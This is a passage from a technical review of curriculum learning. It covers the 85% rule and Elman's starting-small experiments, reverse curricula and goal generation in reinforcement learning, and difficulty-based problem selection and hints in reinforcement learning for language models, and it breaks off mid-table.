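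Curricula rarely matter much for image classifiers, perhaps partly because of the feedback they get. A mouse has to work out the task from rewards alone, while a classifier gets the correct label for every example, including the hard ones. Shaping is therefore more like reinforcement learning with rare rewards. Fading is closer to supervised learning, but it doesn't always help people either. Saglietti and colleagues cite studies that found no benefit when the examples had few features or when the irrelevant features didn't vary. These results fit their theory about learning which inputs to ignore.

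### Help that the teacher later withdraws

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, called this kind of help scaffolding. The tutor does the parts of a task that are beyond the child, so that the child can work on the rest, and helps less as the child improves. The task can stay the same, whereas most machine-learning curricula change the tasks and give the model no help with them.

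*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) mentions a later educational framework that builds on Vygotsky, and describes its ideal difficulty as just beyond the person's current ability. This description keeps the medium difficulty but leaves out the helper. The automatic "teachers" of Graves and colleagues and of Matiisen and colleagues also only choose the next task, without helping the learner do it.

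Suppose a model solves problem A in 95% of attempts, B in 50%, and C and D in none. With a hint, it solves C in 60% of attempts but still never solves D, so C is in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. A rule based on unaided success rates would select B and treat C and D the same. To learn from C, the model needs help during training, such as the first steps of a solution, which some reinforcement-learning methods provide.

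### The 85% rule

Wilson and colleagues calculated which difficulty makes learning fastest for a learner that sorts examples into two classes. An example's true distance from the boundary between the classes is Δ, so a larger Δ means an easier example. The learner perceives this distance as h = Δ + n, where n is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its skill is β = 1/σ, and it learns by reducing σ.

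1. The learner makes a mistake when the noise pushes h below zero. This happens with probability F(−βΔ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Gradient descent on the error rate moves the learner's weights faster when a small gain in skill would remove more errors. The only part of the gradient that depends on the example's difficulty is Δ·p(βΔ), where p is the normal density.
3. To find the best difficulty, set the derivative of this expression with respect to Δ to zero. With x = βΔ, this gives p(x) + x·p′(x) = 0.
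4. For the normal distribution p′(x) = −x·p(x), so 1 − x² = 0 and x = 1.
5. The error rate at that point is F(−1), or 15.87%, which means an accuracy of about 84%.

A learner at any level of skill can only guess at an example exactly on the boundary between two categories, and it already gets very easy examples right. Improving therefore helps most with examples in between. As skill grows, the best examples lie closer to the boundary, but the learner's accuracy on them stays the same.

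The formula in step 2 also gives the cost of missing the target.

| Distance from the boundary ÷ noise | Accuracy | Learning speed relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 5% |

Any accuracy between 69% and 93% gives at least 73% of the maximum learning speed, so there is little reason to aim for exactly 85%.

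The best accuracy also depends on the assumed noise distribution, falling to 82% for Laplace noise and 75% for Cauchy noise. The derivation assumes that learning changes only the amount of noise and that the learner sees one example at a time. It also maximizes progress at the current step, not over the whole run. Wilson and colleagues expect that larger batches could favour some harder examples, and they leave tasks with more than two classes to later work. For a model that learns only from pass-or-fail rewards, a different calculation gives a best success rate of 50%.

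They also report that training at the best error rate is exponentially faster than training at a fixed difficulty. Skill grows with the square root of time at the best error rate, but no faster than the square root of the logarithm of time at a fixed difficulty, because the examples soon become too easy. Random order, however, mixes difficulties. If the examples are spread evenly over all distances down to the boundary, some are always hard enough, and by the same equations, skill grows with the cube root of time. A tenfold gain in skill then takes about 1,000 times as much training, compared with 100 times at the best error rate, so the gap is still large but not exponential.

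In one simulation, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as below five or not. A training program held its error rate at one of six levels from 5% to 30% by choosing easier or harder images. After 5,000 examples, test accuracy was highest at or near the predicted error rate, about 10 percentage points higher than at the worst level. The program chose images by difficulty at all six levels, so the simulation doesn't show how much the rule improves on random order. The difficulty scores came from another network that had already learned the task almost perfectly.

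Wilson and colleagues found the same optimum in a model of how monkeys learn to judge the direction of moving dots, but they ran no experiments on animals or people. They note that psychologists commonly adjust the difficulty of such tasks to keep accuracy at about 80–85%.

### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) proposed that children's limited memory might help them learn language. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had nested clauses, such as "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict the right form of a verb, the network had to remember whether the verb's subject was singular or plural through the words in between.

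When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. Elman saw the same failure with several architectures and settings. He then divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points per phase until it reached 100%. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

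Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried keeping the sentences the same and changing the network. He first cleared the network's memory after every three or four words, then lengthened this interval in stages and finally removed the limit. The first stage needed 12 passes instead of five, but the network again learned the language. With a short memory, it could only learn relations between nearby words, which had much the same effect as training on simple sentences.

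Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, couldn't reproduce the benefit. They used a similar network and six versions of the grammar, five of which had rules about meaning, such as "only dogs bark". They trained half the networks for 26 passes on text in which 75% of the sentences were complex. They trained the other half for five passes each on text with 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences, then for 11 passes at 75%. Each condition had 20 runs, for a total of 240.

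Starting small never gave better results and was significantly worse overall. Among the grammars with rules about meaning, its disadvantage was larger when the relative clauses gave more information about the nouns they described, as they do in English. For example, "bark" in "dogs who bark" is a reminder of "dogs", which helps the network carry information across the clause.

Rohde and Plaut then repeated the test with settings close to Elman's, including a higher learning rate and initial weights near zero. Starting with the full language still gave a lower squared error than the curriculum did, 0.088 against 0.107. With their own settings, the error had been 0.0042. The settings therefore mattered far more than the order, and Elman's network may have failed on the full language because its settings were poor. Weber and colleagues later found the same kind of problem in an image curriculum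 whose gains disappeared once the baseline was well tuned.

Starting small did help in one extreme case, where the error was 0.064 instead of 0.105. Every sentence in the final training set was complex, and the main clause had no connection with the clauses inside it, not even agreement in number. The network had to remember information across unrelated words. Rohde and Plaut argue that natural language is rarely like this. They also think that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without help, and that training on simple sentences can produce internal representations the network later has to rebuild. Zaremba and Sutskever suggested something similar about networks trained on short programs. Rohde and Plaut didn't report a full test of Elman's second method, the growing memory window.

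The dispute was partly about how much knowledge of language children must be born with. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that learners who see only correct sentences can't identify the grammar for most interesting classes of languages. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut object that the proof doesn't apply if sentences occur with different probabilities. A learner that predicts each next word then gets indirect evidence of what is ungrammatical, because some of the words it expects never appear.

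### When harder practice works better

Research on human memory also gives reasons to doubt that practice should progress smoothly from easy to hard. Robert Bjork's term "desirable difficulties" covers conditions that slow learning during practice but improve retention. Examples include spacing practice over several days and interleaving, which mixes different types of problem instead of finishing one type before starting the next. A student who works through ten cylinder problems and then ten cone problems knows which formula to use before reading the question. If the problems are mixed, the student has to choose the formula each time, and typically makes more mistakes in practice but does better on a later test. Some difficulties don't help, such as hearing a lecture in a language the student doesn't know.

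Desirable difficulties slow immediate improvement somewhat but lead to better performance weeks later. This is a problem for methods that choose tasks by current accuracy or recent progress, such as the 85% rule, which sets difficulty to maximize improvement at the next step.

Random order already interleaves the examples thoroughly, and a curriculum that drops each easy set before moving on is closer to practising one type at a time. Findings on interleaving therefore support random order, the usual baseline, at least as much as they support curricula. But order affects people and networks for different reasons. People forget as time passes, and the effort of recalling something strengthens the memory. A network forgets only when it is trained further, so advice about how many days to leave between lessons has no equivalent in ordinary network training.

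### People and networks on the same orderings

In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2022) tested people and networks on the same sequences of new categories. The 242 participants learned to recognize five families of unfamiliar 3D objects, two in the first round and one more in each of the next three. After every round, they were shown objects that hadn't appeared in training and named the family each belonged to. There were 60 possible sequences, so about four people tried each one. The networks trained on the same categories and received each image only once.

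The sequences that worked best for people were somewhat similar to those that worked best for networks. On a measure of disagreement where zero means identical rankings, the two were 0.13 closer than people's best sequences and a random ranking. With only four people per sequence, the human ranking must contain a lot of noise. Singh and colleagues also wrote a program that ranked sequences by how similar the categories looked to a network, but its choices matched the sequences that worked best for people only slightly better than chance. None of this tests easy-to-hard order, because the experiment varied the order of whole categories.

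In related tests on standard image sets, the order of the classes affected the networks' performance less than forgetting did. After learning five classes one at a time, an ordinary network averaged between 19% and 26% accuracy, depending on the sequence, compared with 20% for guessing. On a combined score for accuracy and retention, the best and worst sequences differed by at most 0.09. A network that remembered the first class perfectly and learned nothing else would score 0.4. Replay, which mixed in stored images equal to about 2% of the training set, averaged between 0.69 and 0.99 on the three data sets.

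### Memory, motivation and instruction

The order of a fixed set of examples matters only because learners are imperfect. Wilson and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner with perfect memory reaches the same conclusions in any order when each label depends only on its own example. It multiplies the probabilities of all the examples, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. People and gradient descent fall short of this ideal in different ways, so an order that compensates for a human limitation may not help a network.

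A beginner can keep only a few new things in mind at once, and a simple first lesson stays within that limit. An image classifier has no such limit, since it uses the same computation for hard and easy images. Elman had to impose a memory limit on his network to make it more like a child.

Another difference between people and models is motivation. People who keep failing may give up, and people who always succeed get bored. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which participants who could choose their own tasks picked intermediate difficulty. Medium difficulty may therefore help people partly by keeping them working. Gradient descent applies the same update rule after a thousand failures as after one. Reward-trained models also learn nothing from problems they always fail, but not because they are discouraged.

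Teachers can also tell a pupil which feature to look at or why an answer is wrong, and a single sentence of explanation may replace many examples. A class label contains no such explanation. Language models are a partial exception, because they can use a hint in the prompt without changing their weights. The hint can serve as something like scaffolding, but the model still has to learn to solve the problem without it.

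## Starting near the goal and generating goals in reinforcement learning

In most of the supervised experiments described so far, the order of the examples changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Order can matter far more when the reward is sparse, meaning that the learner gets it only for completing the whole task. An agent that never succeeds by chance then gets no reward to learn from, like the pigeon that never happens to peck the disc.

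### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of 20 binary choices, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. If it starts just before the last choice, it needs about two attempts to find the right action. The trainer can then move the start back one choice at a time, so that the agent faces only one choice it hasn't learned at each stage. At two attempts per stage, the agent learns the whole task in about 40 attempts.

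| Where attempts start | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | about 1,000,000 |
| At a random point | at most 800 |
| One choice further back after each success | 40 |

With random starting points, only one attempt in 20 begins at the choice the agent is ready to learn, so each choice takes up to 40 attempts. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from having easy starting points in any order, and using them in backward order reduces attempts by a further factor of up to 20.

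These figures assume that after one success at a choice, the agent always gets it right. If it gets each learned choice right only 95% of the time, its success rate at the start of the last stage is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 19%, which is still enough to learn from.

In a toy task from Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), the number of training steps grew exponentially with the length of the task when every attempt started at the beginning. It grew only quadratically when the starting point was first placed near the goal and then moved backwards, since a task of length N has N stages and each needs on the order of N steps.

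*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar barrier exists for a small transformer that has to apply a series of operations in the right order. If the transformer is rewarded only for the final result, it can learn short series, but beyond a critical length the initial gradient is exponentially small. Training on worked solutions still works beyond that length because it gives feedback on every step.

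Their theory also includes a case similar to the table's middle row. If the training data mixes different lengths, the model learns the short series first without any schedule, and this makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is smooth when each length is a modest multiple of the one before, but when the gaps are large, training stalls for long periods and then suddenly improves. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained language models on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. The proof assumes that the model can already carry out each operation on its own.

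### Moving the starting point back

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) automated the backward order for robots. The idea is older, and the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists "learning from easy missions" as one of its earliest examples. In one task from the 2017 paper, a simulated robot arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg. Rewarding the arm for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg would not work, because the arm would hold the ring beside the peg and never learn to lift it over the top.

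Their method needs a single example of the finished state, such as the ring at the bottom of the peg:

1. Put the robot in a state from the current list, which at first holds only the finished state, and let it take up to 50 random actions. Repeat until there are 10,000 new states.
2. Pick 200 of these as starting points and add 100 earlier ones, so that the robot doesn't forget them.
3. Train the robot from these 300 starting points with an ordinary algorithm, giving a reward only for reaching the goal.
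4. Keep the starting points from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 1.

The random actions guarantee that every new starting point is physically possible. Changing the joint angles directly, even slightly, could place the arm inside the peg.

The baseline used the same algorithm but drew starting points uniformly from the whole test range, which extended 40 cm from the goal. It succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% on a second task, turning a key in a lock. It succeeded only from starts very close to the goal, such as with the ring already on the peg. About 14% of the test states for the ring task were of that kind. With the reverse curriculum, the robot also succeeded from far away. Florensa and colleagues show the success rates for the reverse curriculum only as curves, averaged over five runs.

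Random starting points work almost as well in the table, but the baseline fails here because a robot arm has far more than 20 possible positions, and few of the random ones are just beyond what it can already do.

A version that expanded from all previous starting points, regardless of their success rates, learned more slowly but still beat the baseline. So a large part of the benefit came from moving the starting points outwards from the goal, and the success-rate filter added more.

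The method requires a simulator that can put the robot in any chosen state. The task must also be one that random actions can roughly undo, such as placing a ring on a peg but not breaking a glass, because those actions have to lead from the goal back to every starting point. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, point out that the starting points at any stage can be a biased sample, which can cause overfitting or slow the expansion to new starting points. To address this, they train several agents in parallel and periodically exchange the networks that evaluate the agents' actions.

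### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

If random actions can't undo a task, a recorded demonstration can supply the starting points instead. Salimans and Chen used a demonstration for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

The demonstration was about 15 minutes of play, recorded with a tool that let the player rewind and correct mistakes, and it scored 71,500. The agent began near the end of this recording. The starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score from that point on. By the end of training, the agent played the whole game from the beginning and scored 74,500. The best previously published score was 41,098.

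The agent's reward was the game score, so it didn't simply copy the recording. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

Moving the starting point backwards gradually seems to have been necessary. Earlier researchers had started attempts from states in a demonstration without moving backwards, but Salimans and Chen found the curriculum "vitally important" for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried a fixed schedule and found that adjusting the pace to the agent's success was crucial. They give no figures for these comparisons.

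Training took 128 GPUs for two weeks and about 50 billion frames, or some 26 years of play at normal speed, so the researchers ran it only once. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also failed on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Starting near the goal makes the reward easier to find, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can cope with situations that differ from the recording.

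### Generating goals

If a robot has to reach many different goals from the same place, training can keep the starting point fixed and make the goals harder over time.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network to propose the goals. They adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates candidates and another learns to judge them. Their Goal GAN works as follows:

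1. Let the untrained agent move around, and train the generator to propose places it happened to reach.
2. Train the agent on a mix of two-thirds generated goals and one-third earlier goals.
3. Mark each goal as suitable if the agent reached it between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. Update the generator so that it proposes more goals like the suitable ones, and return to step 2.

In a maze with several branches, the agent's average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. In another maze, a simulated four-legged robot learned faster with Goal GAN than with goals drawn uniformly, most of which were impossible or still too hard. Rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal also worked poorly, because it learned to stand still.

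Only about 20% of the goals in that maze were within the 10–90% range at any time. A much less efficient version that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones did only slightly better. Results were similar with any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75%.

Another way to generate goals is to train a second agent to set them. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) called the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice acts and then stops, and Bob has to undo what Alice did, or repeat it after a reset. If Alice takes *a* steps and Bob takes *b* steps, Bob's reward is −*b* and Alice's is max(0, *b* − *a*), apart from a scaling factor. If Bob runs out of time, *b* is set to the maximum episode length minus *a*.

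With a maximum of 30 steps, if Bob fails, Alice earns 25 − 5 = 20 for a 5-step task and 18 − 12 = 6 for a 12-step task. If Bob completes the 5-step task in 5 steps, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by choosing the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. Bob can repeat the task after a reset because Alice has just carried it out, but undoing it requires a reversible environment.

In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held it back, because Bob never had to travel far. A trained Alice set Bob longer and longer trips. Self-play eventually did about as well as a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, so this result shows that the curriculum works but not that it is the best way to explore.

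Florensa and colleagues found that self-play learned more slowly than Goal GAN, even without counting the attempts needed to train Alice. In their reverse-curriculum experiments, Alice often got stuck proposing similar starting points. In response to a separate theoretical objection that self-play is unstable, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that the instability depends on Bob improving in a sudden jump, which they consider unlikely in practice.

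*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) later used self-play to train a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. Alice moved the objects and earned 5 points if Bob couldn't reproduce the arrangement. When Bob failed, it also trained to imitate Alice's movements. Bob learned to do hand-designed tasks that were kept out of training, such as stacking blocks and setting a table. Part of this success came from imitation rather than from sparse rewards.

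### Choosing levels and environments

Many simulated games generate levels automatically, and some levels are more useful for training than others. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) scores each level by the error in the agent's predictions of future reward. Schaul and colleagues had replayed individual moves with large errors, and this method extends their idea to whole levels. As *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes it, the training program either draws a new level or replays an old one at each turn. When replaying, it favours levels with high scores and levels it hasn't used for a long time.

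The probability of replaying a level is (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where P_S depends on the level's score and P_C on the time since its last use. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes tests with ρ = 0.3 and a score-based weight of 1/rank¹⁰. The top-ranked level then has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so its P_S is 99.9%. A level gets a new score after each replay and may drop in rank, but the scores of levels that aren't replayed go out of date as the agent improves. On 16 games, average performance on unseen levels improved only when the rule used both P_S and P_C.

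A large prediction error doesn't necessarily mean the agent could do better. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the room for improvement more directly in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, uses regret, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. The best possible result is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its result instead. A third network designs the levels and gets a reward equal to the estimated regret.

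Suppose the second agent solves a maze 80% of the time and the main agent 30%. The estimated regret is the difference, 0.5. It is zero for a maze with no exit, because both agents fail, and for an easy maze that both always solve. This discourages the designer from building impossible mazes, but the estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If neither agent can solve a difficult but possible maze, the estimated regret is also zero.

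In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that common regret estimates often tracked the agent's success rate instead of its true regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Sparse rewards may partly explain this. An agent that always fails a level and expects no reward makes no prediction error, so the level gets a low error-based score even if a better agent could solve it.

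They proposed scoring levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Their method tests the agent on many random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mix of these and new random levels. It beat the regret-based methods in several environments, including mazes and simulated robot navigation. However, it needs extra attempts to estimate p and applies only where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. The 10–90% rule used by Florensa and colleagues is a rougher version of the same idea.

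OpenAI widened the range of environments gradually when it trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The hand's controller trained only in simulation, where details such as friction and the size of the cube never quite match reality. Automatic domain randomization prepared it for these differences:

1. Start with one simulated environment in which every physical setting is fixed.
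2. From time to time, move one setting to the edge of its range and measure performance there.
3. Widen the range if performance is good, or narrow it if performance is poor.
4. Continue training on random settings within the current ranges.

The real hand succeeded in 60% of trials on scrambles that needed 15 face turns, and in 20% on the hardest scrambles, which need 26. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn to make the turns. The method needs a simulator with adjustable settings but no demonstrations. Its curriculum increases the variety of physical conditions, not the number of turns.

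### Revealing part of a solution

Putting a robot in a chosen state takes a special simulator, but a language model can start from any point in a written solution if the earlier steps are in its context. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts has about a 9% chance of containing a correct one. If the model is given the first eight steps, it succeeds 36% of the time, and nearly every group contains a correct attempt.

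Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the reverse curriculum to language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R3, starts the model near the end of a correct solution and moves the starting point back towards the question. It mixes the starting points so that the model doesn't overfit to the easy ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, R3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks.

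Later methods differ mainly in how they withdraw the help. AdaBack, from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025), adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each problem based on the model's recent rewards. It solved a synthetic task with long hidden dependencies on which both supervised training and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. *QuestA* (2025) adds the first half of the solution to hard problems, and later only the first quarter. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition by at least ten points, but this gain is relative to the model's starting accuracy, not to the result of equally long training without hints.

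*POPE* (2026) trains on hard problems both with and without the opening of a reference solution. PrefixRL, described in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur and colleagues, 2026), instead takes partial solutions from the model's own rare successes, so no human or stronger model has to write them. However, this requires a lot of sampling and can't help with a problem the model never solves. Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL reached the same reward twice as fast as a baseline that did supervised training on the successful solutions and then reinforcement learning, even after counting the sampling needed to find those solutions.

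The main dispute is whether the model learns to solve the whole problem or only to finish a solution already begun. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that hints give the model conclusions it should work out itself, and these may be the steps it most needs to learn. The PrefixRL results are evidence against the strong form of this argument, because training only on problems with partial solutions also improved performance without them. The model often used different strategies from those in the partial solutions. Backward schedules also answer part of the objection, since the model eventually has to produce the early steps too.

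### Splitting a problem into checkable parts

Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives the model questions instead of partial answers. Their method, SCRL, works much like a multi-part exam question:

1. Another language model turns the steps of a reference solution into subproblems with checkable answers. The last subproblem is the original problem.
2. The model being trained sees all the subproblems and answers them in order in a single response.
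3. A checker gives credit up to the first mistake. If the model gets the first, second and fourth of four parts right, it receives credit only for the first two.
4. The training program compares the results for each part across a group of responses and updates the model separately on the text of each answer.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, five solve the first part, two also solve the second, and none solves the original problem. Ordinary GRPO would score all eight as failures, so the model would learn nothing from them. With SCRL, the model can learn from the first two parts, which may later help it solve the full problem.

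Half the training attempts use the original problem alone, because that is how the model will see problems in tests. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 4.1 points higher than with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. On the three hardest benchmarks, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.7 points, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 4.6 points.

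The objection to hints also applies to SCRL, though less strongly. The model has to find the intermediate answers, but the subproblems show which intermediate results to look for. The method also needs a reference solution, although Jiang and colleagues report that it did not need carefully edited subproblems or a strong model to write them.

If only the final answer is available, a model can learn to split up problems. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, train one copy of a model to write sub-questions and another to solve the problems. The first copy gets a reward if a solver given its sub-questions reaches the correct answer at least once in several attempts. This test is generous, because a solver that succeeds 30% of the time without help would pass it 94% of the time if given eight attempts,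 even if the sub-questions were useless.

When the second copy's average reward on a problem is low, it uses the sub-questions as hints. It then trains to produce the resulting correct solutions when given only the original question, because it won't have hints in tests. Chen and colleagues noticed that some of these solutions skipped cases that the hints didn't mention, and that training on them directly would hurt performance. They reduced this harm by marking the training data with a separate prompt. They also found that detailed hints improved accuracy on the first attempt, while vaguer ones increased the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

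### Problems written by the model

Some methods don't use an existing set of training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes short programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. Running the program shows whether the answer is right.

The model's reward for writing a task is 1 − p, where p is the success rate on that task, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. A task solved in 10% of attempts earns 0.9, and one solved in half of them earns 0.5. Unlike p(1 − p), this rule favours the hardest tasks that are still solvable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained an average of 10.2 points on coding and mathematics tests, without any human-written training problems. The model had already learned a great deal about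 both subjects in pretraining, and the curriculum built on that knowledge.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to mathematics problems without an external checker. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the Challenger's reward is highest when half the Solver's answers match that answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks.

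Disagreement among the answers can mean that a problem is at the right difficulty, but it can also mean that the wording is ambiguous or that the most common answer is wrong. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of answers labelled correctly fell from 79% to 63%. *Absolute Zero* avoids these errors because a computer can check a program's output, but this limits it to tasks that it can express as code.

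## Keeping language-model reinforcement learning at the right difficulty

Most RLVR runs use a fixed set of problems, so the developer has to decide how often to train on each one. The best frequencies change during training, as problems that were too hard become useful and useful ones become too easy. Most of the methods below adjust the frequencies based on the model's recent success rate.

### Why identical rewards give no signal

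Suppose the model writes G answers to a problem, and rᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO gives answer i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With two right answers out of eight, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

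If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals m, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

For a problem with success rate p, the chance that all G answers are right is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. A group therefore gives a signal with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 95% of the time is as likely to give no signal as one it solves 5% of the time.

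| Success rate p | Groups with a signal, G = 8 | Groups with a signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% |

The success rate p also affects the size of the update. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Before the division by s, right answers make up a share p and have a weight of 1 − p, while wrong answers make up a share 1 − p and have a weight of −p. The average update is therefore p(1 − p) times the difference between the average direction that favours right answers and the average direction that favours wrong ones. In a large group, dividing by s changes this factor to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and only a fifth as large at p = 0.01. The 85% rule has a higher target because Wilson and colleagues derived it for learners that sort examples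 into two classes.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give another argument for medium difficulty. They compare the original model with the best model that training could produce under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original. They claim that the divergence between the two is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the original model's success rate on a problem. This formula is largest at p = 0.5. It is a good approximation when β is large, but it isn't a true lower bound, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1 it gives 0.125 while the exact divergence is 0.120. With a weak penalty, the exact divergence is largest for much harder problems, at about p = 0.1 when β is 0.1. The gradient calculation supports a 50% target better, though it only covers the size of a single update.

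### Discarding groups without a signal

The simplest remedy is to discard groups of answers that all get the same reward and sample more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. At each step, the model answers each problem in a batch 16 times. The training program keeps the problems that got both right and wrong answers, and draws more until it has kept 512. If only half the problems get both, the model has to write twice as many answers per update.

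"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" tested a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME competition. The model scored 30% when trained with plain GRPO, 42% after four changes to the training method, and 50% after dynamic sampling was added. The paper reports one score for each version, and dynamic sampling was added last, so its eight-point gain may depend on the other changes.

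Yu and colleagues say that dynamic sampling hardly affected total training time. The model needed fewer steps, and the time per step depended mostly on the longest answers, so generating extra answers in parallel added little delay. The extra answers still required computation. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling substantially increased computation and held back accuracy after about step 75. It says the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave the worse ones, but the rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops all of a problem's answers together.

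A fair comparison lets each method generate the same number of answers. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, did this with probability problems about dice, allowing 256,000 answers per run. Dynamic sampling reached 25.4% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for uniform sampling from a fixed pool. The test covered only one task and one 4-billion-parameter model, and dynamic sampling's accuracy varied by about six percentage points across four runs. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of dynamic sampling can disappear when methods are compared at the same number of answers instead of the same number of updates.

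Dynamic sampling also discards most of the hardest problems. At p = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 give no signal, so the model rarely trains on those problems even though it can sometimes solve them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards medium difficulty, so it gives hard problems more attempts. The compute required rises quickly with difficulty, since a 90% chance of at least one correct answer takes about 45 attempts at p = 0.05 and 230 at p = 0.01. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) needs less compute. It keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

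### Narrower filters

If medium difficulty is best, a filter could also remove problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Bae and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per problem and a full batch at every step. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Success rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
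| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

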